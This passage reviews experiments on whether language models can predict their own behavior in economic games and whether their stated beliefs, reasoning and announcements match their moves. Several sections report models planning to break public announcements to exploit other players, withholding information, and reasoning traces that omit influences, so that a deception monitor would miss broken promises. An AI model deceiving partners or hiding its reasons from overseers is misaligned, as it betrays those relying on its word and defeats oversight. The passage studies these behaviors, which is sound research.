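The two kinds of study test different knowledge, which may explain why this result seems to contradict the finding that models' self-descriptions are generic. Betley and colleagues tested whether models could report one large change that affected nearly everything they did in some area, while Blandfort and Pawar tested whether models could identify in which of many situations an existing tendency was stronger. Similarly, someone who has just become a vegetarian can reliably report the change but still be bad at guessing which restaurants they will choose over the next year.

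*Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs* (2025) suggests how a model could describe a habit it learned in training without any broader self-knowledge. A very small adjustment, equivalent to changing part of the model's weights along one direction, was enough to produce such self-descriptions. Adding a single fixed pattern to the model's internal activity reproduced the full effect. Perhaps the same adjustment makes the model more likely both to write insecure code and to use words such as "insecure" about its code. The self-awareness was also limited to the area of training, so it wasn't a general ability to introspect.

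Blandfort and Pawar offer a related hypothesis for why predicting single responses is easier to teach, though they have not tested it inside a model. When a model reads a prompt, the activity that will produce its answer already contains information about that answer, and training can teach the model to report it. A rate across hundreds of situations isn't contained in the response to any one of them. Training can teach the rate only as a fact to memorize, which would explain why training on rates helps so little with new kinds of situation.

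If they are right, a model finetuned to keep all its points in the dictator game might correctly describe itself as selfish. It could still fail to predict whether it gives more to a charity than to a stranger, or whether it contributes less to a public good when the other players can't see what it does.

### Training changes the behavior it describes

Finetuning a model on a record of its own behavior may also make that record inaccurate. The same weights produce the model's predictions and its behavior, so changing one can change the other. Kocielnik and colleagues saw a temporary version of this effect when a questionnaire affected how models behaved later in the same conversation.

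Blandfort and Pawar trained each of four models to predict a quirk in its answers to questions about its own behavior. The quirk is how much more often the model endorses a behavior when that means answering "yes" than when it means answering "no". All four became better at predicting the quirk, but training also changed it, by an average of 27 percentage points in Llama 3.3 70B and 5 in Gemma 4 31B. Gemma's new predictions therefore fit its new and old behavior about equally well, with correlations of about 0.95 and 0.94. Llama's corresponding correlations were 0.93 and 0.74. Blandfort and Pawar conclude that the trained model partly describes its behavior before training.

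After training, a researcher has to measure the model's behavior again, and could then train the model on the new record. Repeating this might eventually make the model's predictions match its behavior. But each round could also move the behavior further from where it started, so this would be a poor way to learn how cooperative the original model was.

Training can also make a model easier to predict from other models' behavior. After Gemma learned to predict its rates of agreement, the correlation between its self-reports and its behavior on the bias evaluation rose by 0.41. But the correlation between other models' average behavior and Gemma's also rose, by 0.12, because Gemma had become more typical. Subtracting this leaves a gain of 0.29 that may be real self-knowledge. The models showed no consistent gain on sycophancy or exam accuracy.

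### Predictions of moves in games

Very few studies ask models to predict their own moves in cooperation games. No published experiment seems to have asked a model to forecast its own play in a prisoner's dilemma, dictator game or public goods game and then had it play without seeing the forecast. The nearest evidence comes from models' private plans.

In *When Agents Lie*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had groups of five models play six games for ten rounds. Before each round, every model privately wrote down its planned move. In the diner's dilemma, where players split a bill equally and each gains by ordering the expensive meal, five copies of GPT-5.2 ordered what they had planned at least 92% of the time. In the volunteer's dilemma, where everyone loses unless one player makes a sacrifice, GPT-5.2's move contradicted its plan in at least 27.9% of cases.

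Neither figure measures self-knowledge well. The models saw their plans again just before they moved, so a match may only show that they followed the plan they had just seen. They also heard from the other players between planning and moving, which gave them a legitimate reason to change their plans. And a plan is a decision about what to do, whereas a forecast has to allow for the chance that the decision will change.

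*The AI in the Mirror* (2025) indirectly addresses whether models can predict their own behavior. Models played a repeated public goods game, and some were told that they were playing against themselves. A model that knew how it usually plays could have used this information to anticipate its partner's moves. The information changed contributions by up to 4 points. When instructed to pursue the common good, most models contributed less if they thought they were facing themselves, and when instructed to be selfish, they contributed more. The cooperative models may have expected their copies to defect, but they weren't asked what they expected.

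There is slightly more evidence on how models predict people's behavior. In *Assessing Large Language Models' ability to predict how humans balance self-interest* (2023), GPT-4 overestimated how often people act altruistically in several versions of the dictator game. If models overestimate how generous players are in general, their predictions of their own generosity could be too high even if they don't favor themselves. Only the generic-subject control would distinguish a general overestimate from a self-flattering one.

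The missing experiment would be cheap to run. The dictator game is the best place to start because the model doesn't have to guess what a partner will do. Researchers could vary the recipient, the amount and the cost of giving, ask the model to predict its gift in each case, and measure its actual gifts in separate conversations. For social dilemmas, they could use the scenarios that Abels and colleagues created, which state the partner's rule and so remove most of the guesswork.

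Games may also reveal self-knowledge better than exam questions do. Cooperation rates in Affonso's games differed so much between models that a generic answer would be badly wrong for many of them. A hard test would be to ask GPT-5.2 how often it cooperates in a prisoner's dilemma when the rules appear in plain prose and when they appear as a bulleted list. Ye and colleagues found a very large difference between the two, which hardly anyone would expect from general knowledge of how AI systems behave.

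## Stated beliefs and strategies against the moves that follow

Besides predicting its own play before the game, a model can state during the game what it expects the other player to do, what strategy it is following, and why it is about to make a particular move. It makes these statements to the experimenter or in its own written reasoning, so unlike messages to another player, they give it no obvious chance to deceive anyone in the game.

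Such statements could help explain why a model defected against a partner who would have kept cooperating. If the model correctly predicted that cooperation, low expectations of the partner can't be the reason. The remaining explanations are poor reasoning and a preference for its own points.

### Reading a belief from inside the model

In *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026) compared models' statements about the hidden facts of a game with the information in their internal activity. They tested Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen3 32B and OpenAI's gpt-oss 20B on a poker variant, a party game about finding an impostor, and repeated games with two actions, A and B. In the repeated games, the opponent played A with a fixed probability, which the model had to infer from earlier rounds.

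As a model reads a prompt, each of its layers represents the text as a long list of numbers, h. A *linear probe* is a simple formula that estimates a fact from those numbers:

estimate = W × h + b

To train a probe, researchers collect many games in which they already know the fact, then adjust the weights W and the constant b until the estimates come close to it. The language model doesn't change. A final step turns the estimates into probabilities, such as 70% for A and 30% for B. Sobotka and colleagues took the numbers from just before the model chose its action, and tested the probes on games they had not used for training. They call the result an internal belief. For comparison, they also asked the model the same question in words.

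The probes were more accurate than the models' statements for four of the five hidden facts. The exception was the secret word in the party game, where the researchers couldn't train an ordinary probe and used a cruder method.

"Belief" may be too strong a word for some of these findings. A probe shows that information is present in the model, but not that the model uses it, and the probe may do part of the inference itself. To check for this, Sobotka and colleagues trained the same kind of formula directly on the record of the game. It was nearly as good as the probe at estimating the opponent's strategy, which takes little more than counting how often the opponent has played A. But it did no better than chance at identifying the opponent's type or the game's equilibrium (a pair of strategies that neither player can improve on alone), so the model must have done part of the inference for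 those two.

The researchers also altered the model's internal activity to change its belief about the opponent. In the repeated games, this shifted its choices in the expected direction in about 70% of trials, compared with 50% by chance. The internal beliefs therefore seem to influence play, but only weakly.

### Acting on a belief

A player with a belief about what the opponent will do can find the best reply with a short calculation. Suppose playing A earns 8 points if the opponent plays A and 1 if the opponent plays B, while playing B earns 4 and 5 in the same cases. If the player expects the opponent to play A with 70% probability, A earns 0.7 × 8 + 0.3 × 1 = 5.9 points on average and B earns 4.3, so A is the better reply.

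Sobotka and colleagues made this calculation in 1,000 repeated games with random payoffs. Acting on the decoded belief would have earned more than the model's own play in about 95% of games. The pattern was the same for beliefs the models stated in words.

The 95% counts games with any gain, however small. Even a model that chose the better action with a probability of 0.99 would fall slightly short of optimal play. The size of the gap is more informative. Llama 3.1 70B closed 34.4% of the distance between random and optimal play, equivalent to choosing the better action about 67% of the time, with higher-stakes choices weighted more heavily. Acting on its decoded beliefs would have raised this to about 99%.

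However, much of the gap can't come from ignoring beliefs. When payoffs are random, about half of all games have one action that is better for the player whatever the opponent does. The player can find it by comparing payoffs, without any belief about the opponent. The calculation improved on the models' play in about 95% of all games, so it must have done so in at least nine out of ten of the games with such an action.

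Part of the problem was the answer format. The models had to reply with a single letter, and Llama favored the letter A. It often gave A a probability above 0.9 when A was the best reply, but gave B a much lower probability when B was the best reply. It still favored A when the researchers listed B first. In a prisoner's dilemma, the same bias would make Llama look generous if A meant cooperating and selfish if A meant defecting.

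These experiments measure skill rather than generosity, because the prompt said every player wanted to maximize its points, and only about 1 in 144 games with random payoffs is a prisoner's dilemma.

Newer models do better. For GPT-5.4 mini, acting on its stated beliefs would have raised payoffs in only 8.5% of the two-action games, but in 28.1% of the three-action games. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, which reasoned in writing before answering, stated more accurate beliefs and showed hardly any letter bias. Researchers can't probe these models because the developers don't give access to the models' internal activity.

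### GPT-4 and the alternating partner

*Playing repeated games with large language models*, an older study by Akata, Schulz and colleagues (submitted in 2023, published in 2025), found a similar problem in GPT-4. The model played the Battle of the Sexes, a game in which two players score nothing unless they choose the same option. One option gives GPT-4 10 points and its partner 7, and the other gives the reverse. People often settle this by taking turns, so the researchers programmed a partner that alternated between the options.

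GPT-4 chose its own preferred option in all ten rounds. It matched its partner in half of them and scored 50 points, but would have scored 85 by taking turns. Yet when the researchers asked it to predict its partner's next move, it was right from the fifth round on, and from the third when it observed two other players in the same game.

When GPT-4 had to predict its partner's move before choosing its own, it began alternating in the fifth round and matched its partner in 80% of rounds. In games with 195 people, the same prompt improved coordination and slightly increased joint cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma.

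Knowing what a partner will do doesn't always make a model more cooperative. In Akata and colleagues' prisoner's dilemma, once a partner had defected, GPT-4 defected in every later round, even though the partner went back to cooperating. When the researchers told it in advance that the partner would behave this way, GPT-4 defected in every round, which earned it the most points. It went back to cooperating only when the prompt mentioned that the other player might make mistakes.

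Reasoning models may no longer need to be told to predict first. Sobotka and colleagues read some of Claude Sonnet 4.6's written reasoning and found that the model stated a belief about the opponent without being prompted to.

### Written reasoning and the move

In *Do LLM Agents Exhibit Social Behavior?*, Leng and Yuan (2023) tested whether a model's written reasoning predicts its choice. They gave eight GPT, Llama and Mistral models the dictator game and other standard economic games, and labeled the values expressed in each sentence of reasoning. They call this method SUVA, for state, understanding, value and action. Models were more likely to make a generous choice after mentioning altruism, fairness or cooperation, and less likely after mentioning self-interest or competition.

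We should expect some connection between a model's stated reasoning and its move, because the model writes the move as a continuation of the reasoning. But the connection alone doesn't show that the reasoning led to the move. A model might be bound to defect from the start and then write a selfish justification.

In *Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games*, Tirapongprasert, Das and Dube (2026) had a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model from DeepSeek play 250 prisoner's dilemmas of 30 rounds each against five programmed opponents. After every sentence of the model's reasoning, they cut the text off and measured how likely the model was to defect if it had to answer immediately. They measured its belief about the opponent's strategy in the same way.

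Against all five opponents, changes in belief predicted later changes in the choice better than the reverse. The belief settled 29% of the way through the reasoning when the opponent always defected, and 88% of the way through when the opponent played tit-for-tat (cooperating first, then copying the other player's last move). The choice typically settled 98% of the way through, which is good evidence that this model's choice was not fixed before it started writing.

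The table compares the model's answers before and after reasoning. The best move is the one that earns the model the most points in the long run. The grim opponent cooperates until the model defects once, then defects forever.

| Opponent | Identified correctly, before and after | Probability of the best move, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Always cooperates | 2% → 88% | 27% → 83% |
| Always defects | 91% → 96% | 34% → 94% |
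| Random | 0% → 26% | 32% → 87% |
| Grim | 10% → 21% | 41% → 88% |
| Tit-for-tat | 49% → 51% | 71% → 35% |

A general shift toward defection would produce much the same table, in which reasoning seems to help in every row but the last and leads to a worse result against tit-for-tat. This is because defecting is the best move against the first three opponents, and against grim once the model has defected. For example, the model rarely identified the random opponent but nearly always made the best move against it. Tirapongprasert and colleagues note that the model tends to defect when it is uncertain. Beliefs still made a difference against tit-for-tat, because the model cooperated when it had identified the opponent correctly.

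Defecting against tit-for-tat is a mistake even for a selfish player. The prompt gave a 70% chance of another round after each one, so cooperating throughout earns an expected 3 / 0.3 = 10 points, while defecting throughout earns about 7.3. In 94.6% of the rounds where the model ended with a wrong belief about tit-for-tat, it had held the right one earlier in its reasoning.

That isn't always an inference error. Once both players are defecting, tit-for-tat makes the same moves as a player that always defects, and the prompt showed only the last ten rounds. The model could have told the two apart by cooperating once, but it became more confident as the game went on and rarely tried.

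The written reasoning is also incomplete. Tirapongprasert and colleagues used a tool that lists the words a model is close to producing at each point. In 73.9% of rounds, words about exploitation appeared in these lists but never in the reasoning. This test is easy to meet, since a word only had to be among the top 20 candidates at some point in a long text. Still, it means that the absence of a selfish sentence is weak evidence that nothing selfish influenced the move.

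### Recognizing a strategy from moves

Researchers can also infer a model's strategy from its moves alone. Many well-known strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma depend only on the previous round.

| Previous round | Tit-for-tat | Grim | Win-stay, lose-shift | Forgiver |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperated | Cooperate | Cooperate | Cooperate | Cooperate |
| Only the partner defected | Defect | Defect | Defect | Defect |
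| Only you defected | Cooperate | Defect | Defect | Cooperate |
| Both defected | Defect | Defect | Cooperate | Cooperate |

Researchers usually allow for occasional errors when they look for the strategy that best fits a record of moves. With an error rate of 10%, a strategy that matches nine of ten moves makes the record 729 times as likely as one that matches six (0.9³ / 0.1³). *Nicer Than Humans* (2024) used a similar method on two Llama models and GPT-3.5, in games against opponents that cooperated at random. Other researchers train a classifier on simulated games, though the strategy it identifies can change with the size of the payoffs.

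The four strategies in the table differ only after the player itself has defected. If both players cooperate throughout, their moves fit all four equally well. Pal, Mallela and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem in *Strategies of cooperation and defection in five large language models* by describing each possible previous round to the model and asking for its next move, 50 times per situation.

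Claude Sonnet 4 played Forgiver exactly, and GPT-4o played grim. Gemini 2.5 Pro played close to win-stay, lose-shift, but cooperated only 21 times out of 50 after both players had defected. GPT-5's play fell between win-stay, lose-shift and Forgiver. Llama 3.3 70B was the most tolerant, cooperating 13 times out of 50 after rounds in which only its partner had defected. Yet when these five models played one another for "at least" ten rounds, all of them cooperated in every round, so those games alone would not have shown how their strategies differed.

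Claude kept playing Forgiver when the researchers raised the chance of the game ending after each round to 50%, which left it open to exploitation. A player that always defects against Forgiver alternates between 5 points and 1, averaging 3 per round, the same as from mutual cooperation. If the game may end early, the defector does better because the 5 comes first. At a 50% chance of ending, it expects a total of 7.3 points, compared with 6 from cooperating. Claude's choice may reflect generosity, or Claude may not have factored in the 50% chance.

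### Strategies in words

Pal and colleagues told the models to give no explanation, so their experiment has no stated strategies to compare with the moves. Akata and colleagues suggest such a comparison as future work, and the table of strategies shows how it could be done. For example, if GPT-4o said it played tit-for-tat, it would be right about three of the four situations. It actually plays grim, which differs from tit-for-tat only after a round in which GPT-4o alone defected, so a researcher would have to check that situation to find the error.

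*Evolutionary Dynamics of Cooperation in Next-Generation LLM Agent Systems* (2026) comes closer to comparing stated strategies with play. It extends earlier work in which a model describes an aggressive, neutral or cooperative strategy in words, then turns it into a program that plays the game. Aggressive strategies written by Claude 4.6 cooperated with each other 0% of the time, while those written by Gemini 3.1 Pro did so 41% of the time. Neutral strategies cooperated with each other between 88% and 100% of the time for all four models tested. So it's hard to predict how a strategy will play from a label such as "aggressive" without knowing which model wrote it. But a program always follows its rules, so the study doesn't test whether a model would follow the strategy it describes when choosing moves itself.

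In the ultimatum game, a model can play differently from how it describes its strategy. Yadav, Lan and colleagues (2025), in *Effects of Theory of Mind and Prosocial Beliefs on Steering Human-Aligned Behaviors*, told models to be greedy, fair or selfless while they bargained over $10 for up to five rounds. With each offer, the model chose a label for its strategy, from "very greedily" to "very generously". The six models, which included GPT-4o and o3-mini, date from early 2025 or before.

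An October 2026 revision corrected an analysis that had included combinations of belief and strategy that never occurred. In the corrected results, models almost always chose a label that fitted their assigned belief. But greedy and selfless models still made less extreme deals than the researchers expected. For instance, the researchers expected a greedy proposer to claim at least 70% of the money.

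Yadav and colleagues suggest that training on human preferences may temper extreme behavior, but some of the shortfall was unavoidable. They expected a greedy responder to accept no less than 60%, so two greedy players would need at least 130% of the money. In the 93.7% of these pairs that reached a deal, at least one player had to fall short. This doesn't apply to opening offers, which a proposer makes freely. A model that calls a modest opening claim greedy may be reluctant to take more, or may use the word more loosely than the researchers do.

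### Competence or motive

One way to separate competence from motive is to ask who gains from a questionable move, compared with the alternative.

| Move | Model's points | Partner's points |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 insists on its favorite against an alternating partner | Lower | Lower |
| DeepSeek's model keeps defecting against tit-for-tat | Lower | Lower |
| GPT-4 defects against a partner it knows will cooperate | Higher | Lower |
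| A model cooperates in a last round that it knows is the last | Lower | Higher |

The first two are failures of competence. Neither selfishness nor generosity explains a move that hurts both players, though spite could. Llama's bias toward the letter A is also a failure of competence, because it doesn't depend on who benefits.

The third could reflect a selfish motive, or it could come from reading the game as a request to score points. When Pal and colleagues added the sentence "Maximize your own number of points" to their prompt, Claude, GPT-4o and Gemini switched to defecting almost always. That is a poor strategy in a long game, because two players who always defect earn 1 point each per round, while two who cooperate earn 3. The three models seem to have associated the instruction with defecting instead of working out what would earn the most.

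Cooperation in the last round is the hardest to interpret. In Pal and colleagues' games of exactly ten rounds, only GPT-5 defected at the end. Pal and colleagues treat the other models' cooperation as a failure to exploit the opponent, but a model that valued cooperation in itself would play the same way. The same uncertainty applies to the last-round cooperation that Affonso found in Anthropic's models. Asking a model in a separate conversation for the payoff of each last-round move would help to decide between the two explanations. If the model answered correctly and still cooperated when it played, it probably didn't cooperate because it misunderstood the payoffs.

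## Public promises and private moves

Unlike a self-report, an announcement goes to another player, and a model can profit by breaking it. If a model tells four other diners that it will order the cheap meal, they may order cheaply too, and the model can then order the expensive one at their expense. Researchers often call every announcement a promise and every departure from it a lie, although "I will catch two fish" may only be a statement of plans.

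### When to believe an announcement

Economists call a message *cheap talk* if sending it binds nobody and leaves the payoffs unchanged. Whether to believe it depends on the game. In a *stag hunt*, two hunters can catch a stag only by working together, but either can catch a hare alone. Cooperating means hunting the stag. The payoffs below come from *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* (Lorè, Zhu and Heydari, 2026).

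| | Your points in the stag hunt | Your points in the prisoner's dilemma |
|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 5 | 3 |
| Only your partner cooperates | 3 | 5 |
| Neither cooperates | 1 | 1 |
| Only you cooperate | 0 | 0 |

If your partner in the stag hunt says "stag" and you believe it, your best reply is to hunt the stag too. If your partner expects you to do that, keeping their word is also best for them. Even if you have doubts, the stag is the better choice as long as the probability p that your partner hunts it is above 1/3, because hunting the stag earns you 5p on average and hunting hare earns 3p + (1 − p).

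If you believe a partner who says "I'll cooperate" in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, and you cooperate, they earn 3 points by keeping their word and 5 by breaking it. They want you to cooperate whatever they intend to do, so cooperators and defectors would both send this message, and you can't tell from it which one you are facing. A player who gives up points to keep this promise must care about something besides points. In a stag hunt, self-interest is enough reason to keep a promise to hunt the stag, as long as the player expects the other to hunt it too.

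The stag hunt isn't completely safe from deception either. With these payoffs, a partner who has decided to hunt hare gets 3 points if you hunt stag and only 1 if you don't, so they gain by misleading you into hunting stag.

### Nine models with assigned announcements

Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise*, tested nine models in six one-shot games with groups of three to five players. Three were the public goods game, the diner's dilemma and the volunteer's dilemma. The other three involved a bar that is fun only if fewer than half the players go, a lake that collapses if the group catches too many fish, and a joint project whose reward depends on the lowest effort any player makes.

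In the prompt, the researchers told a model what it had "publicly announced" and what the others had announced, then asked for its move. The models did not write their own announcements. The researchers tested every strategically distinct combination of announcements, so they could calculate who would gain or lose if the model departed from its announcement and everyone else followed theirs.

On average, the models broke their announcements in 56.6% of scenarios. The rates ran from 29.4% for Qwen3-30B to 68.2% for Gemini 3 Flash.

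The 56.6% mainly shows how little an assigned announcement constrained the models, rather than habitual lying. A model that ignored its announcement would contradict it even more often, half the time in the three games with two options and five times out of six in the three games with six options, for an average of 66.7%. The lower observed figure suggests that most of the models were slightly influenced by their assigned announcements, though GPT-5-mini matched the pattern of ignoring them in nearly every game.

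Shi and colleagues sorted the broken announcements into four classes by comparing the result with what would have happened if the model had done what it announced. The shares below are averages of the rates they published for each model and group size.

| Class | Effect on the model | Effect on the group | Share of all scenarios | Share of broken announcements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Win-win | Gains | No worse | 29% | 52% |
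| Selfish | Gains | Worse | 16% | 28% |
| Altruistic | No gain | Better | 3% | 5% |
| Sabotaging | No gain | No better | 9% | 15% |

Breaking an announcement can help everyone. In one example, three players share a lake that collapses if they catch more than nine fish in total. The model has announced a catch of two, and the others have announced four each. If all three keep their word, they catch ten and everyone gets nothing. If the model catches one fish instead of two, it saves the lake and earns a point, so the deviation is win-win. Catching none would also save the lake but earn the model nothing, so it counts as altruistic.

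The sabotaging class includes some gambles. In the volunteer's dilemma, a player who said they would volunteer and then doesn't will gain if somebody else volunteers. If nobody else has announced that they will, the move counts as sabotage, even though the player may have been hoping that someone would.

Not every game allows every kind of deviation, so Shi and colleagues also measured how often models made each kind when they could. The averages were 72.9% for win-win deviations, 38.4% for selfish, 27.7% for altruistic and 19.3% for sabotaging.

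The selfish figure understates what happened in the diner's dilemma and the public goods game, the two games that matter most for cooperation. In both, every profitable deviation harms the group. The published rates imply that models assigned the cheap meal ordered the expensive one about 76% of the time, and that models assigned a contribution gave less than they had announced about 66% of the time. GPT-5 gave less almost every time, while Qwen3-30B never did.

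But the prompts, like those of Tewolde and colleagues, also told the models to maximize their payout, which in these two games means defecting whatever they have announced. The selfish rates therefore show that an announcement rarely outweighs an explicit instruction to earn as much as possible.

### Do the models notice?

Shi and colleagues had another model, GPT-5.1, read the reasoning that accompanied 20,428 broken announcements and rate, from 1 to 5, how much awareness of the deviation it showed. About half of the cases scored 1, meaning the reasoning never mentioned the announcement. In another 4%, it mentioned the announcement but not the deviation. In about 30%, it acknowledged the change in neutral terms, and in the remaining 16%, it used words such as "lie" or included strategic reasoning about the announcement.

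Although the researchers conclude that most models break promises without verbalized awareness, only four of the nine models scored 1 or 2 in a majority of cases. Across all models, 54% of cases received those scores. GPT-5-mini did not mention its announcement in 83% of cases, compared with 19% for Qwen3-235B.

The prompt called for only "brief reasoning", so a model could easily leave out something it had considered. Some of the stated reasoning may not match the move. In one published example, Qwen3-30B gives reasons for keeping its promise to catch no fish, but its recorded catch is five.

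A model that simply works out which move has the highest payoff would probably not mention its announcement in its reasoning. Ignoring the announcement is less alarming than planning to deceive, but it is no better for a partner who relied on it. A monitor that searches the model's reasoning for signs of deception would also miss the broken promise.

### Planned deception and changes of mind

In *When Agents Lie*, Shi and colleagues let the models write their own announcements. Groups of five models wrote private plans before each of ten rounds. Each model then announced a move to the others, saw all the announcements, and chose its move in private.

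A model that announces the cheap meal and then orders the expensive one may have planned to do so, or it may have changed its decision after the announcement. The plan distinguishes these cases, since it includes the expensive meal only in the first.

planned share = broken announcements that already differed from the plan / all broken announcements

The planned share was above 90% in the conditions with the most broken announcements, such as the diner's dilemma for GPT-5.2 and Llama-4-Maverick. How often a model broke its announcements depended heavily on the game.

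| Model, in a group of copies | Game with few broken announcements | Game with many |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | Joint project, 15.3% | Diner's dilemma, 96.7% |
| Llama-4-Maverick | Shared lake, 10.2% | Bar, 98.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Joint project, 0% | Volunteer's dilemma, 61.9% |

Shi and colleagues describe a range of 0% to 98.6% for "the same model", but the 0% is Claude's and the 98.6% is Llama's. Each model's own range is still wide enough to make a single honesty score misleading.

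The volunteer's dilemma was the exception to the planning pattern, with only 4.5% of GPT-5.2's broken announcements planned. A player who hears someone else offer to volunteer has a good reason not to volunteer, and GPT-5.2 may have been reacting to such offers. It broke its announcements in 10% of cases in the first round and in at least a third by the fifth.

The prompts probably encouraged planned deception. They told models to maximize their outcome, asked them separately what they would do and what they would say, and then requested their "ACTUAL action". The high share of planned deception is good evidence that these models can plan to mislead and carry out the plan, but weaker evidence that they would think of doing so unprompted.

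Models can also plan to deceive by withholding information, which this design would miss. *The Structure of Deception*, a master's thesis (Shi, 2026), describes a simulation in which models gathered resources and could talk freely. When those models planned to deceive, they kept quiet about what they knew instead of making false promises.

### The same broken promise, opposite moves

In the diner's dilemma, each player earns 3 points if everyone orders the cheap meal and 2 if everyone orders the expensive one. Groups of GPT-5.2 and groups of Llama broke their announcements at almost the same rate, 96.7% and 98.4%, but in opposite directions. GPT-5.2 announced the cheap meal and ordered the expensive one, earning 2.00 points per round. Llama did the reverse and earned 2.99.

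It isn't clear why Llama would do this. Llama-3.3-70B, an older model in the same family, did something similar in the one-shot games. Whenever it had supposedly announced the expensive meal, it ordered the cheap one, even though its instructions were to maximize its own payoff and this choice lowered it. This could reflect consideration for the others or a failure to work out how the bill is split.

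A single Llama scored lower than the other models it played with. With four copies of GPT-5.2, it averaged 0.82 points per round to their 2.37, and with four copies of Claude, it averaged 0.02 to their 2.62. If the other four always order the expensive meal, Llama gets −1.8 points for ordering the cheap meal and 2 for ordering the expensive one. On that assumption, its averages imply that it ordered the cheap meal in about 31% of rounds with GPT-5.2 and 52% with Claude, far less often than with copies of itself.

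Shi and colleagues suggest that Llama treats announcements as commitments and cooperates when others say they will, whereas GPT-5.2 and Claude treat them as non-binding. This would explain why the difference in payoffs appeared in the first round, when there were no earlier moves to go on. The explanation fits less well with Llama's own behavior, since it hardly ever did what it had announced in this game when it played with copies of itself.

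When Claude and GPT-5.2 played together, their announcements became honest, but they didn't start cooperating. In the first round, about 90% of their announcements were false, mostly promises to order cheaply. By the fourth, they all truthfully announced that they would order the expensive meal. Their average ratings of trust in one another rose from about 1.3 to 4.0 out of 5, but they kept earning 2 points each when they could have earned 3.

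### When messages help

Messages helped more in other experiments. Lorè, Zhu and Heydari had pairs of small models play four games for ten rounds, with or without a one-sentence message before each move. Across 96 combinations of model, game and setting, players switched moves from one round to the next 63.8% of the time without messages and 18.9% of the time with them. Switching fell by a statistically significant amount in 71 combinations and rose significantly in five, all in settings that described the game as a social or team interaction.

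Two models account for most of the average reduction in switching. Without messages, Qwen 2.5 7B switched 94.4% of the time and Granite 3.3 8B switched 91.7%. A player who cooperates at random with a fixed probability p switches with probability 2p(1 − p), which can't exceed 50%, so these models were alternating systematically. Usually both players cooperated in one round and both defected in the next. Messages reduced switching by 83.2 and 73.5 percentage points, respectively. The reductions for the other two models, Gemma 2 9B and Falcon 3 7B, were 14.5 and 8.3 points.

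A low switching rate doesn't show that players kept their word, since a player who promises to cooperate and defects every time never switches. But mutual cooperation also rose by 26 to 30 points in each of the four games, including the prisoner's dilemma. That game lasted ten rounds and the players didn't know when it would end, so even a selfish player could have had reason to agree to cooperate.

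The content of the messages didn't always matter. When Lorè and colleagues replayed fixed histories to Falcon, unrelated filler text steadied its predicted moves as much as its partner's real message did. *Communication Enhances LLMs' Stability in Strategic Thinking*, an earlier study by two of the same researchers (Lorè and Heydari, 2026), had also found steadier play with messages in most of its combinations of model and setting, but only for the prisoner's dilemma.

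Messages can make a particularly large difference in a stag hunt. *Communication Enables Cooperation in LLM Agents* (2025) used a four-player version. Each player gets 10 points if all four hunt the stag, but a player who hunts it without all the others gets nothing. Hunting hare always earns 3 points. Allowing each player to broadcast one word raised cooperation from 0% to 96.7%. Hunting the stag has a higher expected score than hunting hare only if the chance that all three others will join is above 30%. If they decide independently, each must be about 67% likely to join. Seeing the others broadcast "stag" can easily give a player that much confidence. A player who intends to hunt hare also has no reason to lie, because the hare is worth the same whatever the others do.

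*Byzantine Cheap Talk* (El Mir, Takáč and Lahlou, 2026) added a player that always said "stag" but hunted hare. Of the other players, 98% hunted the stag in the first round, but only 43% did in the second. A single liar makes it impossible to catch the stag in this game, so those who kept hunting it got nothing.

Merely knowing that some messages were hidden could also destroy cooperation. When models knew they could see only their two neighbors' messages, the whole group hunted the stag in 5% of rounds. When the researchers hid the same messages without saying so, and also left out the number of players, the whole group hunted the stag in every round. The models seem to have taken the messages they saw at face value until something reminded them that other players might have different intentions.

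Messages do less to increase cooperation in one-shot games. In the prisoner's dilemma experiments in *When Numbers Start Talking* (2026), ordinary messages clearly reduced cooperation between players with different assigned personalities.

### Why people keep their promises

People keep promises even in games where a selfish player would not. In *Promises and Partnership* (Charness and Dufwenberg, 2006), pairs of participants played a trust game once for real money. The first player could opt out, leaving both with $5, or trust the second. A trusted second player could take $14 and leave the first with nothing, or take $10 and roll a die that gave the first player $12 five times out of six. In some sessions, the second player could send a handwritten message beforehand. Promises to roll led to much more cooperation, although the message would make no difference if everyone were selfish.

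Charness and Dufwenberg attribute this to guilt about disappointing someone. In their model, a second player who takes the $14 loses some of its value to guilt:

value of taking the money = 14 − 10 × g × t

Here g is the player's sensitivity to guilt, and t is the player's estimate of the probability that the other player assigns to a roll. Rolling is worth 10, so the player rolls when g × t is more than 0.4. If a promise raises t from 0.5 to 0.8, the sensitivity needed falls from 0.8 to 0.5, and more people will roll.

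A later repeat of the experiment used a double-blind procedure to test whether participants had kept their word to protect their reputation. According to *Comment on "Promises and Partnership"*, the results were statistically indistinguishable from the original results, so being observed probably wasn't why participants kept their word.

Vanberg (2008), in *Why Do People Keep Their Promises?*, tested whether guilt about the other person's expectations was enough to explain the effect. Pairs of students exchanged messages before learning which of them would make the same choice between taking 14 euros and rolling. Vanberg then gave half of the deciders a new partner. The deciders knew about the switch and could read the new partner's earlier conversation, but the partners did not know whether they had been switched. A partner who had received a promise therefore had about the same expectations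 whether or not the decider was the person who had made it.

Students who had promised to roll did so 73% of the time with their original partner. With a new partner who had received the same promise from someone else, they rolled 54% of the time, close to the 52% among students who had kept their partner and promised nothing. People seem to care about keeping their own word, beyond any wish to avoid disappointing others.

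Shi and colleagues, who assigned models their announcements, reason that models that break these promises would probably break their own too. The students in Vanberg's experiment treated other people's promises as hardly binding and still mostly kept their own, so the inference wouldn't hold for people. It may be safer for models, because their only information about the announcement comes from the prompt, and they may be unable to detect that they didn't write it. *When Agents Lie* shows that models often break announcements they wrote themselves, but it used repeated games and none of the same models, so comparing the two studies can't show whether authorship makes a difference.

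### Honesty and cooperation

Whether a player keeps its word and whether its move helps others are separate questions, and the experiments include all four combinations.

| | Keeps the announcement | Breaks the announcement |
|---|---|---|
| Move helps others at a cost | A student promises to roll and does | Llama announces the expensive meal and orders the cheap one |
| Move favors the player | Claude and GPT-5.2 announce the expensive meal and order it | GPT-5.2 announces the cheap meal and orders the expensive one |

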